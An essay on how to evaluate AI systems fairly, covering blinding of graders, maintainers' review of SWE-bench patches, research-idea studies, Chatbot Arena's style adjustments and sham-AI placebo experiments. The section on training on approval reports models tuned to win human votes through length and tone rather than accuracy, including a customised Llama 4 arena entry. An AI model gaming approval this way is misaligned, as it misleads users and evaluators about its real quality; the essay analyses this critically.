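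People who use AI heavily appear to be much better at recognizing AI-generated text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), by Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer, five such readers judged 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. The panel was small, and a majority vote is more accurate than a typical member. Even so, a tester cannot assume that graders are blind just because the public would be. Professionals hired to judge AI work are likely to include some heavy users, who may also be the graders who know most about what the work should look like.

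### Measuring whether the blind held

The direct way to check a blind is to ask graders, after each verdict, whether they think a person or an AI system did the work, with "don't know" allowed as an answer. Asking before the verdict would start them looking for clues.

Letting graders answer "don't know" matters because people will answer a forced question even when it has no right answer. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, asked 251 judges to pick which of two opinion pieces was "written by a human". Both writers in each pair had used the same chatbot, and most of the writers had pasted its text almost word for word, but only one of the two had been warned about AI detection software. Across nearly two thousand answers, the judges chose the warned writer's piece 54.13% of the time. With only 21 writers, a few individuals could have produced this small preference.

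In 2004 the statistician Heejung Bang and two colleagues proposed an index for summarising such guesses in medical trials:

index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) ÷ all responses, including "don't know"

The blinding index runs from 1, when everyone guesses correctly, to −1, when everyone guesses wrongly, and is 0 when right and wrong guesses balance. Suppose 100 graders read a text written by an AI. Sixty say an AI wrote it, 20 say a human did and 20 don't know. The index is (60 − 20) ÷ 100 = 0.40. Forty graders may have recognised the source, while another 40 guessed and were right half the time. The margin of error is about 0.16 either way, so the blinding very probably failed for some graders.

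But the same answers could come from graders who suspect AI everywhere. To find out, the tester needs a separate index for graders who read human work:

| Work shown | Say AI | Say human | Don't know | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI text | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Human text, if graders can tell the difference | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Human text, if graders suspect AI everywhere | 60 | 20 | 20 | −0.40 |

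In the last case, the graders say "AI" equally often whatever they read, much as Llama reported an injected thought on nearly every trial. When graders compare two pieces side by side, the tester can avoid this problem by forcing them to choose which one the AI made.

A rough estimate of how far the result is wrong requires the size of the label effect as well as the index of 0.40. In the Queneau experiment, correct labels lowered the share of people who chose the AI text by 7.5 points compared with the blind condition. If 40% of graders recognise the source and react as those readers did, the bias is 0.40 × 7.5, or 3 points, so a true win rate of 55% would appear as 52%. With the thirteen models as graders, the bias would be nearly 8 points. A bias of this size would matter in a close contest, but it could not bring a win rate of 85% below 50%.

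An index of 0 can also occur when every grader has a firm opinion and half of them are wrong. The effects of the right and wrong beliefs on the average then largely cancel, as they do when a tester averages the results from correct and reversed labels. The individual verdicts will still vary more than they would if no grader had an opinion.

### When a good guess comes from the quality of the work

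A correct guess about who made the work does not always mean that the blind failed. Suppose a grader marks down a financial model because it contains an invented figure, and then guesses that an AI made the model because AI systems invent figures. The guess is right, but the grader had already marked the work fairly. Medical trials have the same problem, because a patient who recovers may correctly guess that she had the real drug. If Mademoiselle B. had gone into convulsions behind the paper screen, she might well have guessed that somebody was magnetising her. Her guess would have been no reason to discard the trial, because the convulsions would have been evidence for the fluid.

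The quality of a text can also mislead graders about who wrote it. Ramos found that evaluators often thought AI-written documents were better and that people had written them. If some graders recognise an AI text by its style while others attribute it to a human because it is good, their guesses can cancel out and leave an index near zero. The index therefore can't prove bias or completely rule it out.

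The objection is sound, but it is a reason to collect more evidence, not to drop the check. It is hard to establish whether a grader guessed the source before or after judging the work. A grader who spots a familiar phrase on the first page may read the rest less generously, then sincerely believe that the errors decided the grade. A tester can learn more by having a second group of readers guess the source without grading, using only pairs that earlier graders rated equally good. If these readers still guess well, something other than overall quality is giving the source away.

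Testers can also ask graders what prompted their guess about who made the work. "It called itself Grok" means the blind was broken, whereas "the totals don't add up" is a judgement of the work. These answers are only a rough guide, since people may not know what influenced them. Showing some graders random labels gives the firmest evidence, because the tester then knows what caused the belief.

### What is lost with the style

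If graders can identify a model by its style, a tester could remove the stylistic clues. Some can be removed without making the work worse for a client, such as a sentence in which Grok names itself or a file name that includes the word "Claude". Removing em dashes would do almost no harm either. But much of what identifies a model is also part of what it does well or badly.

In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and more than half of the PDFs it made contained stray black squares. Converting everything to plain text would have hidden Claude's main advantage and GPT-5's main fault, both of which an employer would have noticed. Telling GPT-5 to check its layouts eliminated the squares and, together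 with other prompt changes, raised its win rate by five points.

For Queneau's exercises the loss would be total, since style was the thing that people were judging.

Another approach is to leave the work unchanged and adjust for style statistically. The data company Scale AI ranks chatbots by which answers users prefer, and its *SEAL Showdown* gives the results with and without such an adjustment. With the adjustment, a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from joint first to twelfth, while Claude Opus 4.1 rose from fourth to joint first. The adjusted ranking is not necessarily fairer, since adjusting for length penalises a model whose answers are longer because they contain more useful information.

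Whether to standardise the formatting before grading depends on the claim being tested. To test whether a model reasons better about tax law, a tester can reasonably put every answer into the same plain format. Testing whether clients would accept the model's reports requires keeping the original format, even if some graders then recognise the source. For a broader claim, it makes sense to grade the work both ways. If a model wins only with its own formatting, the formatting is either a real strength or a clue to the source that graders reacted to. Their later guesses about the source of each answer help to decide which.

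### The vote on GPT-5 and GPT-4o

In August 2025 many people took part in an informal blind test of two OpenAI models. OpenAI had released GPT-5 on 7 August and withdrawn the older GPT-4o. Users complained that the new model was cold and robotic, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within about a day. VentureBeat reported that an anonymous developer then built a website that showed visitors two unlabelled answers to the same prompt, one from each model. After 5, 10 or 20 rounds, visitors learned which model they had preferred.

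A test like this can settle a strong claim by one person. Someone who says that GPT-4o is obviously better should choose it nearly every time. A person with no preference has only about a 1 in 48 chance of choosing it in at least 15 of 20 rounds. If the person making the claim chooses it in only 11 of 20, the claim has failed, as Deslon's did when his most sensitive patient sat calmly in front of the paper screen.

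The website could not show which model the public preferred. VentureBeat reported that a slight majority of the people who posted their results had favoured GPT-5, but gave no count. People choose whether to post, and surprising results are more fun to share. Even a random sample would need around 780 independent comparisons to reliably distinguish a true preference of 55% from an even split.

The blind also removed part of what people were arguing about. The developer had told both models to give short answers without formatting, because otherwise it was "too easy to see which one is which". But one user quoted by VentureBeat had complained about getting a single sentence instead of the usual friendly little paragraph. Telling GPT-4o to be brief makes it more like the model this user disliked. A few isolated answers also could not reproduce the experience of people who had talked to GPT-4o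 for months and thought of it as a companion. They could have preferred GPT-5 on the website and still been right that they had lost something.

Another problem was that the name "GPT-5" covered several models. The website used GPT-5 Chat, which answers without a separate stage of reasoning. Scale AI's users put that model in joint first place after the adjustment for style. They ranked the reasoning version far lower: 14th at its lowest reasoning effort, 19th at the middle setting and 21st at the highest. Other benchmarks had suggested the opposite order. Scale AI then asked annotators to write prompts to compare the reasoning model with its rivals, and the model lost most of those comparisons too. It won only 26% of 82 comparisons with Claude Opus 4.1.

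So a vote for "GPT-5" on the website is weak evidence about the reasoning model, and Scale AI's low ranking of that model does not contradict the vote. The ranking cannot confirm the vote either, because it did not include GPT-4o.

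## The outcome: from a convulsion to a judgement of quality

Two commissioners heard Dame P.'s crisis through a closed door, and neither had to judge its quality. Claims about AI can seldom be tested without such a judgement. If a developer claims that a model writes good code or has good research ideas, somebody has to judge the code or the ideas, and the verdict depends on who judges, at what stage and by what standard.

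Blinding does not solve this problem. If the verdict is a poor measure of what the developer claimed, a perfectly blind test will give an unbiased measurement of the wrong thing. The crisis was also a poor measure for anyone who, like Deslon, wanted to count cures.

### Code that passes its tests

A program that runs tests on code is a completely blind grader, because the result doesn't depend on who wrote the code. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, uses such a program to grade models on 500 real problems from twelve open-source software projects. For each problem, a model proposes a patch, which is a set of changes to the project's code, and the patch passes or fails that problem's tests.

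In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of whether maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, would accept the patches that pass. It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 by human programmers, covering 95 of the benchmark's problems. The projects had already merged all 47 human patches into their main code.

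The maintainers said whether they would accept each patch or ask for changes, and gave their main reason. METR told them the patches had passed automated tests. It also asked them to overlook a patch's lack of new tests, which made the standard slightly easier for the models to meet. In the main analysis, METR counted every AI patch that failed the benchmark's tests as one a maintainer would have rejected. That seems fair, because in a small check the tests wrongly failed a valid patch on only one of 27 problems.

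The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their own projects had once accepted all of them. Many of the rejections were probably close calls, since on average the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being acceptable. A reviewer this strict would turn down some of a perfect programmer's work, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the rate for human patches:

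corrected rate = share accepted ÷ 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its corrected rate is 0.34 ÷ 0.68, or 50%. This means they accept the model's patches half as often as those of programmers whose work was good enough to merge.

After this correction, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their automated scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of problems but satisfied the maintainers on only about 23%, or 33% after correction.

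The correction is exact only if maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch. If they accept some bad patches, the corrected rates are too high. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the corrected gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty, but the gap is substantial even at 16 points.

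Many of the rejections were about code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. In other cases the patch broke something else or did not fix the problem, so the tests did not fully measure even whether the code worked. The choice of outcome also greatly changed METR's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was about 50 minutes by the automated tests and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions, although METR warns that these estimates are unstable.

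### How blind the maintainers were

METR describes the maintainers as blinded. They knew some patches came from people, but not which ones. METR concedes in a footnote that the maintainers could have worked out which were which. The human patches were already in the projects' public code, so a maintainer might remember them, and AI-written code often has recognisable mistakes and quirks. METR does not report asking the maintainers to guess, so nobody can calculate a blinding index.

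A maintainer who remembered merging a patch would have had a reason to accept it again, which would raise the human baseline and make the models look worse. But the maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human patches, so memory cannot have helped them much. Maintainers may also have recognised AI patches and judged them more harshly. In the Queneau experiment, the AI text lost 7.5 points among human readers when it was correctly labelled. Code review is a different task, but an effect of that size would explain less than half of the corrected gap.

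The gap also varied by project: 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since pytest had only one reviewer, the study cannot show whether the project or the reviewer has unusually high standards. Adding a second pytest maintainer would help to answer that, but improving the blinding would not.

METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults, and does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The models had one attempt at each problem, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises, so the study did not compare people and machines under equal conditions. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally see during a review. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the gap may well be larger or smaller for current models. METR found some evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly than the automated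 scores, but the difference was much smaller and no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release.

### Research ideas before and after the work

The stage at which graders see the work can matter as much as the standard they apply. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 language-processing researchers to each write a proposal for a new project on one of seven topics. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. It generated 4,000 ideas per topic, removed duplicates, and ranked the rest by repeatedly picking the better of two proposals.

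The researchers blinded their evaluation more carefully than most. They had a language model rewrite every proposal in the same style, and one of them checked that the human ideas were unchanged. A small group of experts who tried to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Removing differences in style was legitimate here because the claim was about ideas, not writing.

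Seventy-nine researchers then scored the proposals on a scale from 1 to 10. For novelty, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 and the human ideas 4.84, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The overall scores were much closer, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ones. The human ideas may not have been their writers' best, because 37 of the 49 writers had come up with theirs on the spot.

The reviewers hardly agreed with one another. Si and colleagues repeatedly split the reviewers of each idea into two groups and checked whether both groups picked the same ideas as best and worst. They did so 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. By the same measure, reviewers of papers about language models at a major AI conference in 2024 agreed 71.9% of the time. GDPval's experts agreed on 71% of their comparisons, though by a different measure. The reviewers' overall scores correlated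 strongly with how exciting they found an idea and hardly at all with how feasible they thought it was.

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) took the next step and had the ideas carried out. Each of 43 researchers received a randomly assigned idea on a topic they had chosen, without being told whether a person or the AI system had proposed it. They spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the core method. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers and code blind.

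| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas: proposal | Human ideas: finished project | AI ideas: proposal | AI ideas: finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The human ideas finished slightly ahead, but that lead is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. Several differences become significant if every review counts separately, but this treats four or five opinions of the same project as independent. The AI ideas therefore lost their advantage, but the study does not establish that the human ideas were better.

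The proposals' scores also did little to predict which projects would turn out well. The correlation between overall scores at the two stages was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. These figures are imprecise because each group had about twenty ideas, and noisy reviews would hide part of any real relation. Still, they give little support for using proposal scores to choose between projects.

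Si and colleagues found that reviewers of the proposals often assumed the method would work. One wrote that the project would deserve acceptance at any conference if the experiments succeeded, but added that they might not. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and they noticed missing comparisons and high costs. Some AI proposals also promised more than anyone could deliver in three months. Six planned human evaluation, which the researchers who carried them out replaced with automatic evaluation. Leaving those six out did not change the conclusion.

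The way the system selected its ideas may also have contributed, though this is only a conjecture. Si and colleagues had chosen its ranking method for its success at predicting which papers a conference had accepted, so the top proposals were the ones that looked most acceptable on paper. People also spent less time on the AI ideas, about 94 hours each compared with 113 for the human ideas, but reviewers gave both groups nearly identical marks for code quality and for keeping to the original idea. All the projects were about prompting language models, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model, so the results may not hold for other kinds of research or for current systems.

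The 2024 study had the better-tested blind, but its result was misleading for anyone who wanted to know whose ideas would lead to better research, because its reviewers were predicting the value of projects that nobody had yet carried out.

### Expert and lay readers

Different judges can also reach opposite verdicts on the same work at the same stage. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), three AI models and writers trained at leading American creative-writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of fifty well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Two groups of readers, 28 writers from those programmes and 516 college-educated members of the public, then compared pairs of human and AI passages without being told which was which.

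When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the quality of the human writing, while the general readers slightly preferred the AI's. The trained readers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%. These win rates are converted from the odds ratios that Chakrabarty and colleagues report, 0.13 and 1.82. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. Because the two odds are reciprocals, the result is the square of the odds of choosing the AI passage, so 0.13 represents a weaker preference for the human writing than nearly eight to one.

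The general readers agreed with one another about writing quality little more often than chance would produce. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For writing quality, it was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the general readers. With 516 readers, a study can still establish an average preference of 57% quite firmly. That average is useful to a company that sells to all of them, but it is a poor guide to what any one reader will like.

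The researchers then fine-tuned one of the models, ChatGPT, by training it further on the complete works of each of thirty authors. Both groups now preferred the AI's writing, the trained readers by 58% to 42% and the general readers by 70% to 30%.

Fine-tuning may have caused this reversal by changing the quality of the writing, by repairing a blind that had failed, or by both. An automatic detector identified 97% of the ordinary models' passages as machine-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned model's. Among the ordinary models' passages, the trained readers were less likely to choose those the detector rated most likely to be machine-written, while the general readers were not. The trained readers may have disliked the clichés as bad writing, or they may have recognised the passages as machine-written and marked them down. They had also written the human passages, although nobody judged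 their own, so they had a professional interest in the result, much as the physicians on the 1784 commission did.

Even with a perfect blind, the trained readers and the public might have disagreed, with no neutral way to decide between them. A literary magazine has good reason to care about the trained readers' opinion, and a publisher of popular fiction may care more about the public's. The claim "the model writes as well as a professional" can't be tested until the tester specifies whose judgement counts. A tester who decides that after seeing the results can choose whichever group gave the more welcome answer.

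### How length and formatting sway votes

The largest collection of lay judgements of AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors send a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The research group LMSYS started it, and the company Arena, formerly LMArena, now runs it. The votes are blind in that visitors choose before they see the models' names, but visitors are judging the whole answer, including its length and formatting.

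The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning the results of paired contests into ratings like the Elo scores on GDPval-AA. If *a* and *b* are the strengths of models A and B, then:

probability that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*x*), where *x* = *a* − *b*

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. To separate style from the rest, LMSYS added terms for it:

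*x* = *a* − *b* + *g* × *z*

Here *z* measures how much more of some feature A's answer has than the other answer, and *g* is the weight voters give that feature. The computer estimates *g* along with the strengths. For length, *z* is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, then rescaled. Because of this division, a 20-word difference counts for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 words but almost nothing between answers of 500 and 520.

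*Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) reports a weight of 0.249 for length and weights of 0.031 or less for lists, headings and bold type. If two models are equally strong but A's answer is longer by one unit on the rescaled measure, *x* is 0.249 and A wins 56% of the votes. If A instead wins 60% with the same advantage in length, *x* is 0.405. Subtracting 0.249 leaves 0.156, so A would be expected to win about 54% with answers of equal length.

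With the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. In 2025 Arena extended the method to emojis and tone. Very cheerful answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and models known for an expressive manner, such as Grok-3, did worse once the formula accounted for it.

LMSYS acknowledged that these adjustments rest on correlations in the votes and cannot separate the effect of length from that of any quality that goes with it. An experimenter can swap the labels on a passage without changing its text, but cannot double the length of an answer without changing something else about it. The closest equivalent would be to write a short and a long version of each answer with the same content and show voters one or the other at random. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of this kind.

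Style effects also differ between uses. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the company stopped adjusting its ranking of search tools for style, because the effects there were unlike those in ordinary chat. In May 2026 it found two further biases in votes cast during longer conversations. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had already been talking to, so Arena added a term for each bias. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes an adjustment for how long an answer takes to load. Before fitting the formula, evaluators have to decide whether loading time is a nuisance or part of the product, which depends on what the ranking is for.

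### Training on approval

Votes become less reliable as a measure of quality once developers train models to win them. Usually, people choose the answer they prefer from each pair, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices, often with the Bradley–Terry equation. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores higher.

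This process cannot identify why people approved of an answer. If voters reward both accuracy and length, the chatbot can improve its score through either, and length is much easier to increase. Suppose a new version has gained 0.1 in real strength and its answers are one unit longer. With LMSYS's weight for length, *x* is 0.349, and the new version beats the old one 59% of the time. With the real improvement alone, it would have won 52.5% of the time. Anyone who looked only at the votes would greatly overestimate the model's improvement.

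In a well-known case from April 2025, LMArena announced that Meta's Llama 4 entry had been "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena complained that Meta should have made this clearer, and it changed its own rules. This version was among the models that fell in the ranking when LMArena adjusted for tone and style. Without such an adjustment, it ranks ninth in an example from *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published ranking software, which uses votes released in July 2025. It owed part of its position to its manner, although the votes cannot show how much of that manner came from the customisation.

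In July 2026 Arena reported that it had extracted more than two million factual claims from answers on its site and used AI search agents to estimate the probability that each was true. About 87% of the claims in ordinary chats were true. Models that people preferred were only slightly more accurate than others. Nearly every company's models had been gaining in human preference over time, but only OpenAI's had also become steadily more accurate. The accuracy of Google's and Anthropic's models had stayed about level over the previous year, and the most accurate Gemini models were still the 2.5 series, which was several generations old by then.

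One would expect that result if companies were training on approval and approval were only loosely tied to accuracy. It is not proof, because Arena observed finished models and did not vary their training. People may also have preferred the newer models for good reasons other than accuracy, such as better reasoning or clearer explanations. The accuracy measure is also biased, because it compares the average truth of the claims in each answer. An answer with one true claim beats an answer with nine true claims and one false one, though many readers would learn more from the second. Arena therefore combines the accuracy and preference results, and by default gives accuracy a weight of 25%.

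Replacing the voters with a model does not avoid the problem. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) examined training methods whose developers had claimed success because model graders preferred the results. It found that those preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well the trained models behaved.

### Outcomes that a computer can check

For some claims, graders are hardly needed. A mathematician or a model can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, where every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program checks each step, and neither the author's reputation nor the style of the proof affects the result. Anyone who doubts the result can run the check again. This makes the check a better outcome measure than the crisis, since a patient might have faked a convulsion and the commissioners could not replay it.

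With such an outcome, the judge doesn't need to be blinded, and a single success can settle a strong claim. If the claim is that a model can prove a particular theorem, one checked proof is enough, and a sham control or a hundred repetitions would add nothing. How much help the model had is a separate question.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a statement that uses it carelessly may be true for a trivial reason. A theorem's assumptions can also contradict each other, in which case anything follows from them. An expert can look for these faults without reading the proof, because they are in the statement, which is usually far shorter. People also have to judge whether the theorem is interesting.

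Many other claims can be narrowed until a computer can check them, such as whether a program runs faster than the old one or a calculation gives the right number. SWE-bench Verified narrows its claim to whether a patch passes the tests, and METR's maintainers showed that a patch can pass without being good enough to merge. Being good enough to merge is the larger claim, and the one a software company would pay for. A tester can report both results, as METR did, provided that nobody uses the test results as evidence that the patches are good enough to merge.

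## The placebo: what counts as an inert version of an AI system

A test with blind graders and a sound outcome measure can still mislead, because the result also depends on what the system is compared with. The commissioners of 1784 could leave out Deslon's gestures, but an AI system seldom has one active part that a tester can leave out. If a company's assistant helps people work, the help might come from the model, the screen layout, the extra time people spend on the task, or their belief that something clever is assisting them.

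A placebo in the strict sense not only lacks the ingredient under test but matches the real treatment in every other respect. Suppose that *R* is the average outcome with the real system, *P* the average with the placebo and *N* the average with nothing. Then:

*R* − *N* = (*R* − *P*) + (*P* − *N*)

The first difference on the right is the effect of the ingredient, and the second is the effect of everything else that comes with the treatment, including belief. A trial that compares the real system with no system measures only the sum of the two.

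In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) distinguish a "placebo study", which compares a sham with nothing, from a "placebo-controlled study", which compares a sham with a working system. They searched a large library of computing research and found 27 papers that took placebo effects into account. Only four of these had compared a sham with a working system.

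### Naming the ingredient

Researchers can't design a placebo until they specify which ingredient is supposed to produce the effect. "This chatbot helps people with depression" could be a claim about its therapeutic method, about talking to a machine, or about receiving any attention at all, and each version needs a different placebo. The same problem arose with injected thoughts, where a random vector is the right placebo only if the claim is about the vector's meaning.

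| Claim | Ingredient | Possible sham | What the sham fails to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system helps people solve puzzles by adapting the difficulty | The adaptation | The same screen and puzzles with a false description | That the difficulty ignores mistakes, if the user checks |
| An explanation helps people judge a forecast | What it says about this forecast | A fluent explanation of another forecast | The mismatch with the figures on the page |
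| A chatbot's therapeutic method relieves depression | The method | A chatbot that makes conversation without it | The missing exercises and advice |
| A new model is a better assistant than the old one | Whatever changed between the models | The old model under the new name | Differences in speed and style |
| An AI assistant saves programmers time | Any useful AI help | An assistant that gives useless answers | Its uselessness, within minutes |
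| A model can pass for a person in conversation | The model's command of language | A much simpler chatbot | Almost everything |

The table omits human work because it can serve as a comparator but not as a sham. A professional's report is a different product from the machine's, with its own strengths. Comparing the two, as GDPval does, shows a client which to prefer but cannot isolate the effect of one part of the AI system. Giving people no help shows what they would have without the product, which is often what a buyer wants to know, but it does not separate the effect of their belief in the product from its other effects.

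### Three fake AI systems

The easiest sham to build is a false claim that an AI system is present. Kosch and colleagues asked people to unscramble words online and analysed the results of 255 of them. They told one group that it would get no help, and a second that the puzzles would become easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. They told the third that an AI would monitor them through their webcams, estimate their stress from their heart rate and facial expressions, and adjust the puzzles accordingly. In fact, everyone got the same 20 puzzles in random order.

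Those who believed the puzzles responded to their mistakes expected to do better than the group with no help, and still rated their performance higher afterwards. The webcam story had no clear effect on expected or self-rated performance. Actual performance hardly differed between the groups, which solved 70.6% of the puzzles with no help, 71.1% with the supposed response to mistakes and 67.6% with the supposed webcam system.

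In a second experiment, 75 people each attempted 40 puzzles with no help and 40 with the webcam story, with the order reversed for half of them. This time the story raised their expectations, from about 21 puzzles solved without the AI to 24 with it, and after finishing they still thought they had done better with it. They had actually solved 61.2% of the puzzles with the sham and 60.8% without it. The reported statistics imply a margin of error of nearly six percentage points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a small improvement.

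Kosch and colleagues also found that people who expected more help from the AI did better with it. This is weak evidence that belief improves performance. The story led people to expect to solve three more puzzles on average but did not change their average score, so any gains among those with high expectations must have been offset by losses among the others.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tried to lower expectations as well as raise them. They attached electrodes to people's fingers and said that an AI would use the readings to adjust the pace of a task. In each trial, people had to identify a letter shown for a twentieth of a second. Thirty-one people read that the system was reliable and had improved performance in the past. The other 33 read that it was untested and risky, and had made earlier users perform worse and feel more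 stressed. Everyone did 200 trials with the AI supposedly on and 200 with it supposedly off.

The bad description made little difference, and both groups expected to do better with the AI. They did do slightly better, averaging 604 milliseconds and 90.1% correct when the AI was supposedly on, compared with 611 milliseconds and 89.4% when it was supposedly off. In a follow-up survey, Kloft and colleagues made 46 people prove they had understood the bad description. On average, even these people expected the system to make them faster, but unlike the earlier participants, they didn't expect it to help them get more answers right.

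The third experiment, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), used an ordinary office mouse. "AI washing" means advertising a product as AI when the AI does little or nothing. Twenty-eight students clicked on targets of various sizes and distances with the same mouse, described in three ways: as a plain mouse, as a mouse with AI that smoothed out jerky movements, and as a mouse with AI that read the user's pulse and sweat through a sensor under the other hand.

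| | Plain mouse | "Predictive AI" | "Biosensor AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1–7) | 3.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Speed and accuracy combined (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Missed clicks | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Workload (0–100, lower is easier) | 39.2 | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| Usability (0–100) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 |

Only the rise in expectations was statistically reliable. The biosensor mouse scored ten points lower for usability, perhaps because people had to keep one hand on a sensor, but this drop was not statistically significant under the stricter of two tests.

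### How much the three experiments disagree

Kosch and colleagues found better ratings without better performance, Kloft and colleagues found better performance, and von Felten and colleagues found neither. These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies used different ratings. Kosch and colleagues asked people how well they had done with the supposed AI, which comes close to asking them again what they expected. Von Felten and colleagues used standard questionnaires on workload and usability. All three teams measured workload, and none found a reliable effect on it.

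The evidence for better performance is also weaker than the title of Kloft and colleagues' paper suggests. They report an effect size of 0.12 for speed, which is the average gain divided by how much the gain varied from person to person. With the 58 people in that analysis, a simple comparison of each person's two averages would give a *t* statistic of 0.12 × √58, or about 0.9, below the usual threshold of about 2. They found a clear effect because their model used more than 22,000 key presses. The model accounted for some people being faster than others, but not for the sham helping some people more than others.

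Only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI, and the gain was no larger for believers than for sceptics. If expectation caused the gain, believers should have gained more. People may have concentrated harder when the screen showed that a system was active, or the gain may be due to chance.

The effect, if real, is tiny. Seven milliseconds is about 1% of the response time, and practice between the first and second halves of the session saved 23 milliseconds. People also did about 1% better with the biosensor mouse than with the plain one, but with only 28 participants, that difference can't be distinguished from zero. Together, the three experiments suggest that a fake AI reliably raises expectations, sometimes raises people's opinion of how they did, and changes measured performance by about 1% or not at all. However, all of the tasks were short and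 simple, and belief might matter more over weeks of work, when it can affect whether people persist.

A sham is therefore most valuable when the outcome is somebody's opinion. In the mouse study's interviews, most of the students said they had noticed the AI's support, and they called the predictive version "smoother" and "faster". One was pleased not to have to make such large hand movements. Nobody suspected that the mouse contained no AI, and a company that collected only testimonials would have had excellent ones for it.

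### Explanations with nothing to explain

A sham can also replace one part of a working system. Many AI products explain their answers, and an explanation might help because of its content or just because it is there. In the classic test of this, published in 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues asked people at a photocopier to let them go first with five pages. Sixty per cent agreed when given no reason, 94% when the reason was being in a rush, and 93% when it was "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. With twenty pages, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason.

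*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to AI-written explanations. A forecasting program predicted a household's electricity use for each of 60 weeks, and language models wrote short accounts of how it had reached each prediction. Judges estimated how far off the prediction was by choosing one of four sizes of error, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They always saw the underlying figures. Some also saw the real explanation, and others saw an explanation of a different week.

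| Explanation | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Real | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| From a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The judges were language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, standing in for human readers, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about people. Accuracy did not differ reliably between the three conditions. The real explanations clearly raised confidence, but the increase with the mismatched ones fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.051). The two kinds of explanation did not differ reliably from each other, but this does not show that their effects were equal. Lukassen and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they conclude that the presence of text raised confidence and its content did not matter.

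The sham is also debatable. An explanation from another week has the great merit of being as long and fluent as the real one. But it gives the judge false information, whereas the reason given at the photocopier gave no information. A judge who compares the sham with the figures may notice the error or be misled by it. If the sham had lowered accuracy, nobody could have said whether the real explanations helped or the false ones did harm.

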